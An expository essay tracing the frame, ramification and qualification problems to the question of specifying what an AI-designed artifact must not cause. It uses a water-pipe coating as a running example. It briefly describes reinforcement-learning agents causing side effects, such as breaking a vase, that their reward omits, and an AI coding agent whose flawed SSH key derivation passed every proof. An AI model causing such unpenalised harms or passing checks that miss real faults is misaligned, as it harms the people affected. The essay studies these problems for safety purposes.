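# The frame, ramification and qualification problems as precursors of specifying what an AI-designed artifact must not cause

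## Three problems about describing actions, and a question about designed artifacts

The frame problem arises in describing actions in formal logic. A formula can state what an action changes, but a program that reasons from it cannot conclude that anything else stayed the same unless somebody adds formulas about what the action leaves alone. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers later named two related problems. The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of an action, and the qualification problem concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work.

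Researchers in logic-based AI have more or less solved the frame problem in its original technical form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem*. Philosophers adopted the name for the wider epistemological problem of how a reasoner can tell which consequences of an act are relevant without examining them all.

These problems all concern how much somebody has to write down before a machine can prove that a plan will work. They have a new application now that AI systems can deliver work with a proof that it meets its specification. If the work is an object people will live with, its specification has to cover what the object must not cause as well as what it must do.

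### The telephone

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a course of action will reach its goal. Such a program needs facts from which a proof exists and the ability to find that proof. They worked only on the facts. To separate the two problems, they imagined a "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me", that does not search for proofs itself. An experimenter presents the steps of a proof, and the program checks them and acts once the proof is complete.

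Their language is called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody could write one out in full, so users of the language only state facts about situations. A fluent is a property whose value can change from one situation to the next. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, and height(b, s) is the height of a falling body b in s. An action takes one situation to another, and result(p, σ, s) is the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in s.

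An effect axiom is a formula saying what an action changes. One of theirs, given here with its variables spelled out, concerns a safe:

has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) ∧ at(p, safe, s) → open(safe, result(p, opens(safe, key), s))

If p has a key that fits the safe and p is at the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with that key.

The trouble arose in an example about a telephone call. Person p wants to talk to q and plans to look up q's number in the telephone book and then dial it. The premises are the obvious ones. p has the book, and q is listed in it. p learns a listed number by looking it up. Anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person who is at home gets into conversation with that person. q is at home, and p has a telephone.

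The premises do not prove that the plan works, though it seems to follow from them. They put q at home and the telephone in p's hands in the opening situation, but p dials in a later one, after looking up the number. None of the premises rules out that looking up a number makes telephones disappear or sends q out of the house. Human readers find these possibilities absurd, but the plan cannot be proved to work unless they are ruled out.

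McCarthy and Hayes repaired the example by rewriting one premise so that, after someone looks up a number, q is still in the same place and p still has whatever p had before. The proof then works. They called this repair "quite ad hoc" and noted that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions.

Formulas of this kind, which specify that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged, are now called frame axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a smaller example, in which painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position. These two effect axioms alone do not imply that an object is still blue after someone paints it blue and then carries it into the garden, because moving it might have changed its colour. Adding two frame axioms solves this, one that moving an object does not change its colour and one that painting it does not change its position.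 In a larger domain, most actions do not change most properties, so the number of frame axioms is close to the number of actions times the number of properties, while the number of effect axioms stays small. The frame problem is to state what actions do not change without writing nearly all of those frame axioms.

The 1969 paper already sketches a remedy. One could attach a set of fluents to a "frame", describe each action by the fluents it changes, and presume the others unchanged. An assignment statement in a programming language works this way, giving one variable a new value and leaving the rest as they were.

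### The torn page and the blocked duct

Even if the telephone stays put, the call can fail. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways: someone may have torn out the page with q's number, someone may have inked the number out, the telephone company may have printed it wrongly, p may be blind, q may have got a telephone only recently, the telephone system may be out of order, or q may be suddenly incapacitated. Adding a condition to the premise about dialling deals with each of these, but they wrote that "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish". They tentatively proposed a way of writing that an action *normally* has its result, and warned that it might prove useless. They had no doubt that the underlying problem, "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong", was important.

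This became the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list in advance all the conditions that must hold for an action to work. Ginsberg and Smith's *Reasoning About Action II* traces the problem to a 1977 paper by McCarthy about crossing a river, where one condition is that no passing hawk has dropped a cow turd on the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. The better-known version, in McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980), has a rowboat, whose oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken and must fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule for using a rowboat is almost impossible to apply, and "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements".

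Ginsberg and Smith used another of McCarthy's examples, a car that will not start because there is a potato in the tailpipe, to separate three difficulties within the qualification problem. Checking every condition before every action may take too long, writing all the conditions down may be infeasible, and the language may be unable to express some of them. They set out to solve the first two difficulties and put the third aside. That was reasonable for their purposes, but the third is a different kind of problem, because neither faster checking nor more thorough listing helps when the language cannot express a condition.

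The ramification problem is that recording everything an action changes is as unreasonable as recording everything it doesn't, because many of the changes are indirect. Winslett (1988) asked which facts remain true when someone performs an action (the frame problem) and which facts must change (the ramification problem). Thielscher's *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing* uses the standard example of an electric circuit with a switch and a light bulb. One would like to write only that toggling the switch changes its position. A general law about the circuit should then imply that the light comes on.

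Ginsberg and Smith give the example of a room ventilated by two ducts, one of which is blocked by a plant. When somebody moves a chest onto the other, the room becomes stuffy. It would be unreasonable to include stuffiness in an axiom about moving furniture. The effect can instead follow from a separate law that the room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked. The example also shows how the frame and ramification problems interfere with each other. A frame axiom stating that moving a chest leaves the air in the room unchanged would be true of almost every move, but false of this one. Logicians have since developed several technical treatments of indirect effects and failed preconditions.

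The term "ramification problem" came out of research on design. Ginsberg and Smith credit it to Finger, whose 1987 work is listed in the references of *Ramification and causality* as *Exploiting constraints in design synthesis*.

### Taking a conclusion back

People get by without frame axioms because they rely on the rule of thumb that a fluent keeps its value unless something is known to change it. This no-change default is also called the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it, for a reason McCarthy set out in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a section of the 1980 paper. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that new facts can add conclusions but never remove one. If a sentence q follows from a collection of sentences A, and a larger collection B contains all of A, then q also follows from B, because the proof from A uses only sentences that are also in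 B.

The no-change default must allow conclusions to be withdrawn. If we are told that somebody moved a red chair, we conclude that it is still red, but we withdraw that conclusion if we learn that they moved it into a pot of paint. Reasoning in which a new fact can have this effect is called nonmonotonic. McCarthy proposed a form of it called circumscription, in which we assume that the only things with a certain property are those that the known facts force to have it. In the rowboat example, we assume that nothing prevents the boat's use except what follows from the known facts. If those facts don't imply a missing oar or any other problem, we conclude that the boat can be used, and we withdraw that conclusion if we learn of a leak.

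McCarthy's paper describes a person, "the dunce", who is given the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Six people must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The dunce suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out, and then suggests a helicopter and a winged horse. When the exasperated puzzler gives away the solution, the dunce objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. McCarthy argued that probabilities are little help here, because people settle on the normal reading before they have thought of sea monsters, let alone how likely they are.

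Circumscription rules out the dunce's suggestions because, by convention, nothing exists in a puzzle beyond what the text and common sense imply. That convention doesn't hold on a real river bank, where McCarthy added that one would treat the same conclusion as a hypothesis. The inference depends on whoever wrote down the facts having included all the relevant ones, which the author of a puzzle can make true by stipulation.

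### A design that arrives with a proof

The Missouri program checked proofs that a human gave it. Today an AI system can also write the proof. Here, a certificate is a machine-checkable proof that a design meets a stated specification, given a stated world model, which is the formal description of the surroundings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) seek guarantees of this type for AI systems and their outputs. Their scheme combines a world model, a safety specification stating which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. They ask that the world model cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification, and overestimate them where feasible. They acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise in general, although proposals exist.

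The specification determines which effects are relevant under that definition. The world model may leave out any effect that no clause of the specification bears on, and the certificate will be just as valid.

Such cases already exist in software. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI coding agents wrote security software and proved properties of it, and the proof tool discharged 49,280 obligations. In one component, a prototype of the SSH protocol for secure connections between computers, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. Every obligation passed, and the opening handshake with an independent SSH program worked. The fault appeared only when the first encrypted packet decrypted wrongly. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover the order of the fields because no one had specified it.

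The swapped fields kept the software from doing its job, and a test against another program was bound to expose that eventually. Philipp describes another gap that is closer to harm. A cryptographic routine can compute the right answer and still leak secrets through the time it takes, and no proof about its answers will detect the leak. Philipp was able to remedy this with a separate timing test because cryptographers already know that timing leaks exist.

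An example from mathematics shows how much people still have to read when a machine checks the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the formal statements of what they prove to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. A machine can check the proofs, but a human expert has to judge whether the statements mean what mathematicians had asked. This is harder than the length of the statements suggests, because they rely on 218 definitions written specifically for them.

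That reader's job is even harder when the specification is for an artifact. A mathematician who audits a formal statement can compare it with a conjecture that others posed, often decades earlier. The reader of a harm specification, the part of a specification that lists what an artifact must not cause, has no such original. Careful reading can show that a clause is wrong, but a missing clause leaves nothing to read. So when an AI system returns a design and a certificate, who writes down what the artifact must not cause, and can they ever finish?

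### A coating for water pipes

Suppose a water utility asks an AI system for a coating for the inside of drinking-water pipes to prevent corrosion. The system returns a recipe and a certificate that the coating meets the utility's specification. The certificate is based on a world model with 5 actions: coating a pipe, letting the coating cure, running water through the pipe, letting water stand in it, and flushing it with disinfectant. The model has 40 fluents, including the rate of corrosion, the pipe's inner diameter, and the water's temperature, acidity and lead content.

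Suppose that each action changes 3 of the 40 fluents. It then leaves 37 alone, and the 5 actions together need 5 × 37 = 185 frame axioms, against 15 statements of what changes. One of the 185 says that flushing pipe w leaves its bore as it was:

bore(w, result(p, flush(w), s)) = bore(w, s)

A sixth action that changes 3 fluents would require 37 more axioms. A new fluent that none of the 5 actions changes would require 5 more.

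The number of formulas is the lesser worry, because a computer can print 185 of them in an instant and logicians have found ways not to need them. The greater worry is that the model's vocabulary may lack a relevant term, as in the potato example. If the model has no fluent for bacteria living on the pipe wall, no axiom about change or the lack of it mentions bacteria, and the proof still succeeds.

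The frame problem appears here as the question of what the coating must leave unchanged. The water's taste, acidity and lead content should stay the same, and so should the health of the people who drink it. Statements that something stays the same had a different role in 1969, when the aim was to assume that p still had a telephone as a step in a proof about a conversation. Here, the utility wants the system to prove that the lead content does not rise.

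The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects. The coating may stop corrosion, as the utility asked, but also use up some of the chlorine that keeps the water safe. With less chlorine, bacteria multiply downstream in uncoated pipes. An axiom for coating a pipe would not include these indirect effects. They could be derived from general laws linking the coating to chlorine and chlorine to bacteria, but only if someone had written both laws into the world model.

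The guarantee also has conditions, which raise the qualification problem. The certificate might assume that the wall was dry when the crew applied the coating, that the water never gets hotter than some limit, and that no plumber later cuts the pipe and leaves a bare edge. An engineer at the utility could extend this list indefinitely, as one can with the rowboat. When a condition fails in the telephone example, p hears no voice on the line and knows that the plan has failed. When a condition of the coating's guarantee fails, people may not notice, because the coating is underground and the water still runs from the tap.

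## The view that nobody can list everything an artifact must not cause

Several AI safety researchers doubt that anyone can list every unwanted effect, and they have compared the difficulty to the frame problem. They encountered this difficulty while training software agents, some years before AI systems began returning designs with proofs. By then, philosophers had been making a stronger case for decades, starting from the robots of classical AI.

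### The vase

The safety researchers work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer writes the reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the agent's surroundings. Suppose the task is to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the function rewards a quick delivery and has no penalty for breaking the vase, the agent will knock it over. Researchers call this a side effect, meaning an effect on the surroundings that the task did not require. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but would also need penalties for harm to the carpet, the lamp and anything else the agent could damage.

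In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues wrote that the side effects problem "is related to the frame problem in classical AI", citing McCarthy and Hayes but giving no argument for the link. They wanted to avoid penalising every possible disruption one by one because that takes a lot of human input. They thought this approach might be enough for an agent in a narrow set of environments, but was unlikely to scale to more complex and varied ones.

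Two years later, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) again called the problems related, and this time explained how. To prevent side effects, somebody must consider every aspect of the environment that the agent should not change, which they saw as "the same challenge" as specifying everything an action leaves unchanged. They concluded that an extensive definition of side effects is "difficult at best". Instead, designers usually watch the agent misbehave, amend the reward function and try again. This is tedious, and it does not address side effects that the designer neither foresaw nor observed.

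Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, wrote that avoiding side effects "poses a version" of the frame problem, because each action can have many effects and explicitly penalising all the bad ones is impractical. They imagine a factory robot whose true reward function would tell it to assemble widgets without spilling the paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring workers, "etc.", where "etc." covers the remaining bad effects that nobody knows how to write out.

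Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, credited the comparison to a 2019 paper by Shah and colleagues and explained where the mistakes will occur. They divided the reward into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task is. Designers find the task part relatively easy to specify, because they built the agent for that task and have thought about it. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, so it is more prone to error. The water utility's engineers, likewise, have thought about corrosion for years and can say precisely how much they will accept, but they have had no reason to think about most of the other things a new pipe coating might do.

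These papers make the comparison in their introductions, as a reason to look for a general penalty on change, which would spare the designer from writing a list of side effects. None of them proves that such a list cannot be finished. One problem with such penalties is that some versions reward an agent for interfering with what other people are doing. They may not remove the need for a list either. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that "low impact" might be easier to capture than everything humans want, but that a measure of impact that leaves out human preferences probably can't be useful. One example discussed there, from Stuart Armstrong, is an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but they might mind a great deal if it was special in some way, so somebody has to tell the agent which water matters.

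### The battery and the bomb

Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, presented the philosophers' version of the problem through a story about three robots.

The robot R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon. R1 finds the key, works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery with it, and does so. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact in its memory but had not drawn the conclusion that the bomb would also come out.

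The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans as well as their intended effects. Faced with the same wagon, R1D1 proves that pulling it out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

The next model, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and that it puts each irrelevant one it finds on a list of things to ignore. It is still adding to the list when the bomb goes off again.

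Dennett used a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to explain why labels don't help a system that reasons by deduction. Classical logic is monotonic, so a system given extra axioms about relevance still produces all the unwanted theorems, plus "annoying statements about their irrelevancy". Better knowledge would not help either. Dennett imagined an R1D1 that knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. The robot still has to find the number for the bomb among all the others before time runs out.

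Reviewers checking the pipe coating for harms could fail in each of these ways. One might know that the coating reacts with chlorine and that chlorine keeps bacteria down, but approve the design without connecting the two facts. A more thorough reviewer might work through the consequences one by one, confirm that the coating will not change the colour of the road above or the sound of the water in the pipe, and still be working when the utility has to decide. A third, told to look only at what matters, would need a way to know what does, and listing the harmless effects would take as long as examining them.

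The analogy is weak in one respect, because the story depends on the bomb's deadline. Dennett acknowledged this, saying that a creature that needs a million years to solve a problem is not intelligent. A water utility can wait a year for a review and run many computers in the meantime, so plodding through consequences is less absurd for a design than for a robot outside a door. R1's mistake, however, does not depend on a deadline. R1 was also better placed than many reviewers, because it already had the fact about the bomb in its memory, while a reviewer may never have come across the reaction with chlorine.

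Dennett's point about the phrase "other things being equal" bears even more directly on specifications. People use the phrase all the time when they reason about plans, because it spares them from saying which other things they mean or what counts as equal. Anyone who could say so would not need the phrase. A contract for the coating might likewise require that it "cause no other harm", and a conscientious contractor would know roughly what to do. A proof checker can't use those words until somebody defines them, which requires writing the list of harms that the contract left out.

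### The spoon in the cup

Dennett admitted to borrowing the name "frame problem". Hayes had called the wider difficulty "the whole pudding", to distinguish it from the problem that he and McCarthy had described. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), his notes on an earlier version of Dennett's paper, McCarthy agreed with most of it but wanted to keep "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved. For the wider one he liked "the prediction problem", a name used by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. Hayes wrote that the philosopher Jerry Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Lormand (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem*, also judged the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the original, but added that somebody has to meet them if human thought is to be explained as computation. The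 complaint about the name is fair, but it does not resolve the wider difficulty, which is called the epistemological frame problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the frame problem with a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. The robot must update its record of where the cup is, but not its records of the room temperature or the teapot's position. But if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The philosophical question is how the robot could ever establish that it has revised everything that needed revising, which it must do before it can safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

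Fodor also had a reason for believing that no rule could specify in advance where to look. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) contrasted thinking with reflexes. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, however certain you are that the friend would never touch it, because the reflex has no access to what you know about your friend. Fodor called such processes encapsulated, and held that perception is largely like this too, since an optical illusion persists after you learn that it is one. But thinking brings together information from seemingly unrelated fields, and Fodor took scientific discovery as the model for it. If that is right, anything one knows could turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action. Whether the coating is safe might depend on the chemistry of chlorine, on how plumbers cut pipes, or on what a hospital at the far end of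 the network does with its tap water.

Even a fast process with access to everything needs somebody to think of what to look up. The encyclopedia entry makes this point in reply to an objection based on internet search engines. A search engine needs a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", among billions that don't, but somebody must first have had the idea that bananas and mandolins were worth looking up together. Similarly, the reviewer can probably find out in an afternoon whether the coating reacts with chlorine, once she wonders whether it does.

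Another suggestion is to write down which facts are relevant in which contexts, but this also requires rules for recognising the context. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup can now be filled, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to know about the patch of shelf that the cup was covering. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, uses a variation on Dennett's story to show how easily such rules go wrong. If the temperature outside the room were −100°C, which none of the robots considered, the cold would freeze the bomb and R1's plan would be a good one. To recognise a context, one has to pick out its relevant features, but two dots in a drawing are eyes only to someone who has already seen that the drawing is a face. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded that the programmer faces "a regress of contexts", in which each one has to be interpreted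 through a broader one.

Dreyfus did not think people are caught in this regress. On Gryz's account, he regarded the frame problem as a pseudoproblem that AI had created for itself by treating intelligence as the manipulation of stored facts, when people mostly rely on skill, on having a body and on what they value. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, traces the diagnosis to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. A robot builder can drop that assumption and try another approach, but someone writing a certificate can't, because a specification is a representation and a proof can use nothing else. An experienced water engineer may feel uneasy about a coating without being able to say why. That unease may be worth acting on, but it has no effect on the proof until somebody turns it into a clause in the specification.

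### Dinner for Granny

McDermott replied to the philosophers that programs already get by with what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. When the robot acts, it updates only the parts of its description of the world that the action affects and leaves the rest as it was. It never examines the colour of the walls, so it doesn't run out of time as R1D1 did. It also doesn't consider a spoon in the cup, because its goal doesn't involve spoons. Most symbolic AI programs have used some variant of this strategy.

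The strategy suits a robot that only has to make tea, but it suits a harm specification badly, because that is meant to catch effects unrelated to the goal, such as the one involving the spoon. Dennett had made a similar objection to an early planning system by Fikes and Nilsson, quoting the ecologist Garrett Hardin: "you don't do just one thing". The system assumed that an action changes only what its definition says it changes. Under that assumption, somebody who carries a plate from the kitchen to an armchair leaves behind the turkey sandwich on it, because the definition of carrying a plate doesn't mention the sandwich. Dennett expected each amendment to the definition to create new problems. Fodor made a different objection to the strategy, arguing that "most things stay the same" is true only given the right choice of properties.

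McDermott also pointed out that people miss consequences. A chess novice overlooks a losing move even though everything needed to foresee it is on the board. Dennett agreed that people do this, and described how they plan to move a piano, even walk through the whole operation, and then get stuck on an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suspected that people stay out of trouble less by planning well than by remembering the mistakes of others and checking their progress often. Those habits help less with a new coating, since there are no past mistakes with it to remember and nobody will see it once the trench is filled in.

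Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, used the point about human limits to attack Fodor's whole idea of rationality. In their example, you have invited Granny to dinner and decide to cook osso bucco, because she likes Italian food and has complained that you always give her kedgeree. You have forgotten that she once said good veal was impossible to find. You considered only some of the relevant evidence, as everyone always does. If rationality required all of it, they ask, why stop at your own memory and not search the libraries as well? When they ask how the mind manages the enormous effort of being rational in Fodor's sense, they answer, "The short answer is that we don't." On their account, the mind attends to whatever is easiest to notice or recall, continues while the effort is producing new conclusions, and turns to something else when it no longer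 does.

The dissertation *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* argues that Fodor relies on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy, and recommends replacing it with one that people can meet. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that Fodor confuses ordinary common sense with what the scientific community has accomplished over millennia. If so, the gap between human thought and computer models of it may be an illusion.

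According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor answered that human limits explain why a reasoner must draw a boundary somewhere, but not where to draw it. A boundary is harmless if nothing relevant lies beyond it, but the reasoner was trying to find out what is relevant. Sperber and Wilson propose a rule for stopping, but acknowledge that it would "terminate too early some processes with great hidden potential". They say this is one reason an individual has so little chance of making a scientific discovery.

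Their reply is convincing as an account of how people think, but it is less helpful for writing a harm specification. A disappointing dinner does little damage, so a rule that sometimes stops the search too early is acceptable. The harms of a coating may be rare, delayed and hard to think of, and a search that follows the path of least effort will tend to miss them. Pinker's objection is also much weaker here, because vetting a new material is scientific work, carried out by many people over a long time. Fodor's comparison with science therefore fits it better than it fits the choice of a main course. Sperber and Wilson acknowledge that lasting collective enterprises come closer to Fodor's standard than any individual does.

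The replies do show that an unfinished list is no reason to give up. Utilities choose pipe materials without considering everything, much as people do when they cook dinner. A certificate that rules out two hundred known harms is more useful than one that rules out ten, although it still doesn't certify that the coating is harmless.

### Too long, too costly, or never known to be complete

"Nobody can list everything" can mean three things, and people who compare side effects to the frame problem do not always say which they mean.

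The view can mean that the list is too long to write. This meaning is the closest to the 1969 complaint about the number of frame axioms. Turner and colleagues seem to have it in mind when they call it impractical to penalise every bad effect, as do Krakovna and colleagues in 2018 when they worry about the human input required. But the length of a list depends on the language used to write it. A single clause forbidding the coating to release any substance into the water covers thousands of substances. An AI system can also write out a very long list, so this is the least troubling of the three meanings.

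It can also mean that checking the list takes too much work, which was R1D1's difficulty and which McDermott called the computational aspect of the frame problem. The work grows steeply once effects can combine, as the two blocked ducts did. If a harm can arise from two of the 40 fluents in the coating's model changing together, a reviewer has 780 pairs to consider. If it takes three, there are 9,880 combinations, and with 1,000 fluents there are about 166 million. Nobody could read through that many, but a reasoning program may be able to rule out most of them at once, and faster computers help with the rest. A certificate also helps, because checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it.

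Finally, the view can mean that nobody can know that the list is complete. Fodor was asking about this problem, and the remedies for the other two don't solve it. A short formula can omit a harm as easily as a long list can, and a fast checker checks only the clauses somebody wrote. The remark by Krakovna and colleagues about side effects the designer did not foresee concerns this problem, as does the warning by Lindner and colleagues that, however many times a reward function is revised, there is no guarantee about what the agent will do in a new situation.

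This last claim does not imply that every list has a gap. Through skill and luck, an engineer might list every harm that the coating could do, but nobody could know that the list was complete. The claim also does not hold on a chessboard, or in the small artificial worlds in which early AI programs moved blocks about. There the designer fixes the relevant properties beforehand, so a list that covers them all is complete. The claim does hold for a pipe under a street, because nobody fixes beforehand what the pipe will touch or who will drink from it.

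## The view that logic solved the frame problem

Logicians replaced the long list of frame axioms with one general rule, the no-change default. Making the rule precise enough for a computer to reason with was the hard part, and it took about twenty years. One promising attempt failed on a story with only three actions.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) added a new kind of rule, the default, to classical logic. A default has a premise, a justification and a conclusion. We may draw the conclusion if we know the premise and the justification is consistent with everything else we can conclude. Reiter regarded these conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

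Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, explains the idea with three people and a room. Alice is in the room, and Bob and Carol are not. Then Bob enters. With the subscript 0 for the time before Bob enters and 1 for the time after, the facts are

In₀(Alice), ¬In₀(Bob), ¬In₀(Carol), Enter(Bob)

and there is one effect axiom, that anyone who enters is in the room afterwards:

Enter(x) → In₁(x)

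It follows that Bob is in the room at time 1. It does not follow that Alice is still there or that Carol is still outside, which is the frame problem again. Reiter's frame default, fitted to this example, is

In₀(x) : M In₁(x) / In₁(x)

The premise stands before the colon and the conclusion after the slash. M means "it is consistent to assume". If x was in the room, and we can assume without contradiction that x is still there, then x is still there. A matching default covers people who were outside the room.

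Alice was in the room, and nothing we know contradicts her still being there, so we conclude that she is. Carol stays outside for the same reason. Bob was outside too, but the effect axiom puts him in the room. Assuming that he is still outside would contradict this, so the default does not apply to him. Nobody had to write a formula saying that Alice or Carol stays where she is, and a thousand more bystanders would not need one either. Reiter's general version of the default covers any property and any action.

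The definition looks circular. Whether an assumption is consistent depends on what else we can conclude, and some of those conclusions come from defaults. Reiter avoided the circularity by starting with a guess, a set of sentences E. We then derive everything that follows from the axioms and from those defaults whose justifications are consistent with E. If the result is E itself, E is an "extension" of the theory, a stable set of beliefs.

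A theory can have more than one extension. Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are not pacifists by default, then Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. Lifschitz, like Hanks and McDermott, counts a sentence as following from the theory only if it is true in every extension, so neither conclusion about Nixon follows.

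Reiter did not try the frame default on any particular domain. Lifschitz writes that in 1980 one could say only that it looked promising.

### As little abnormality as possible

McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, took another route to the same end. Circumscription, which McCarthy had earlier used to assume that nothing was wrong with the rowboat, now had to keep fluents from changing. The method adds a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", and axioms like this one:

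R₀(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → R₁(x)

If x has property R at time 0 and is not abnormal, x still has R at time 1. This axiom alone implies little about what persists, because everything might be abnormal. Circumscription therefore considers only the models of the axioms (the possible states of affairs that make them all true) in which the set of abnormal things is as small as possible. One set counts as smaller than another only if the other contains all its members. A sentence follows if it is true in all of these minimal models.

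McCarthy tried this on a world of blocks that a robot could move and paint. He hoped that in every minimal model, moving a block would change only that block's position, and painting a block would change only its colour. But the theory had minimal models in which other things changed. Hanks and McDermott showed why with a much simpler example, known as the Yale shooting problem because they both worked at Yale.

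### The gun that unloads itself

Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person who is alive at the start. Hanks and McDermott describe this with four axioms. The person is alive in the opening situation, S₀. Loading the gun makes it loaded. Shooting someone with a loaded gun makes that person dead, and is abnormal with respect to staying alive. Any fact true before an event is still true after it unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. S₁ is the situation after loading, S₂ the situation after waiting, and S₃ the situation after the shot.

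The intended reading works forward in time. Nothing requires loading to be abnormal with respect to being alive, so the person is alive in S₁, where the gun is loaded. Nothing requires waiting to be abnormal either, so in S₂ the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded. The gun is then fired, and the person is dead in S₃. The only abnormality in the story is that the shot ends a life.

We can also reason backwards from the assumption that the shot is not abnormal with respect to staying alive. Then the gun cannot have been loaded in S₂, because shooting with a loaded gun is always abnormal in that way. But the gun was loaded in S₁, so it must have stopped being loaded during the wait, which makes the wait abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. The person survives. This story also satisfies all four axioms and contains exactly one abnormality.

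Every model of the axioms contains at least one abnormality, and neither story's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both models are minimal. Circumscription can conclude only what is true in both, which means it can conclude little more about the end of the story than that the person is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same result when they stated the problem in Reiter's logic, using a default that things are not abnormal, and in McDermott's own logic.

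Hanks and McDermott traced the failure to the order in which people make assumptions. We assume that things are normal starting from the earliest moment, so that anything abnormal happens as late as possible. Yoav Shoham had built a logic around that preference, and it gives the right answer about the gun. Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied, because the answer came entirely from the preference rather than from the general logic. They complained that circumscription axioms usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory". They also noted that the preference is not always right, since if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

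*Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that other examples later defeated Shoham's approach too. It says researchers have since accepted that the goal is to exclude changes that no action causes, rather than to keep the number of changes low. The gun's unloading should therefore be excluded because no action causes it, even though it is only one change.

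### Every change needs an explanation

One can exclude such changes by listing the actions that can produce each kind of change. Andrew Haas proposed axioms of this type in 1987. Schubert (1990) developed the idea in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* and named the axioms explanation closure axioms.

In an example that Schubert adapted from Haas, a robot R holds an object and walks across a room. The older method needs a frame axiom for walking, another for painting, and so on for every action that leaves the robot's grip alone. Schubert uses one axiom instead. In the notation that later became common, where do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, it is

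holding(R, x, s) ∧ ¬holding(R, x, do(a, s)) → a = putdown(R, x) ∨ a = drop(R, x)

If the robot stops holding x, it has put x down or dropped it. Walking is neither, so the robot is still holding x when it arrives. The proof uses only classical logic and the further premise that actions with different names are different actions. Without that premise, walking might be another name for dropping. The same approach solves the second shooting story. If a gun can stop being loaded only when somebody unloads or fires it, it is still loaded after a wait.

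These axioms are brief because few actions change any given fluent, while each action leaves a great many fluents unchanged. Schubert argued that the closure axioms together should be about as complex as the effect axioms, since writing them roughly means changing "if" to "if and only if". He admitted that the argument is informal, because it depends on what a "natural" description of a domain looks like. But people do seem to have this sort of knowledge. People asked why the grass is wet, for example, will suggest rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow, and few other causes.

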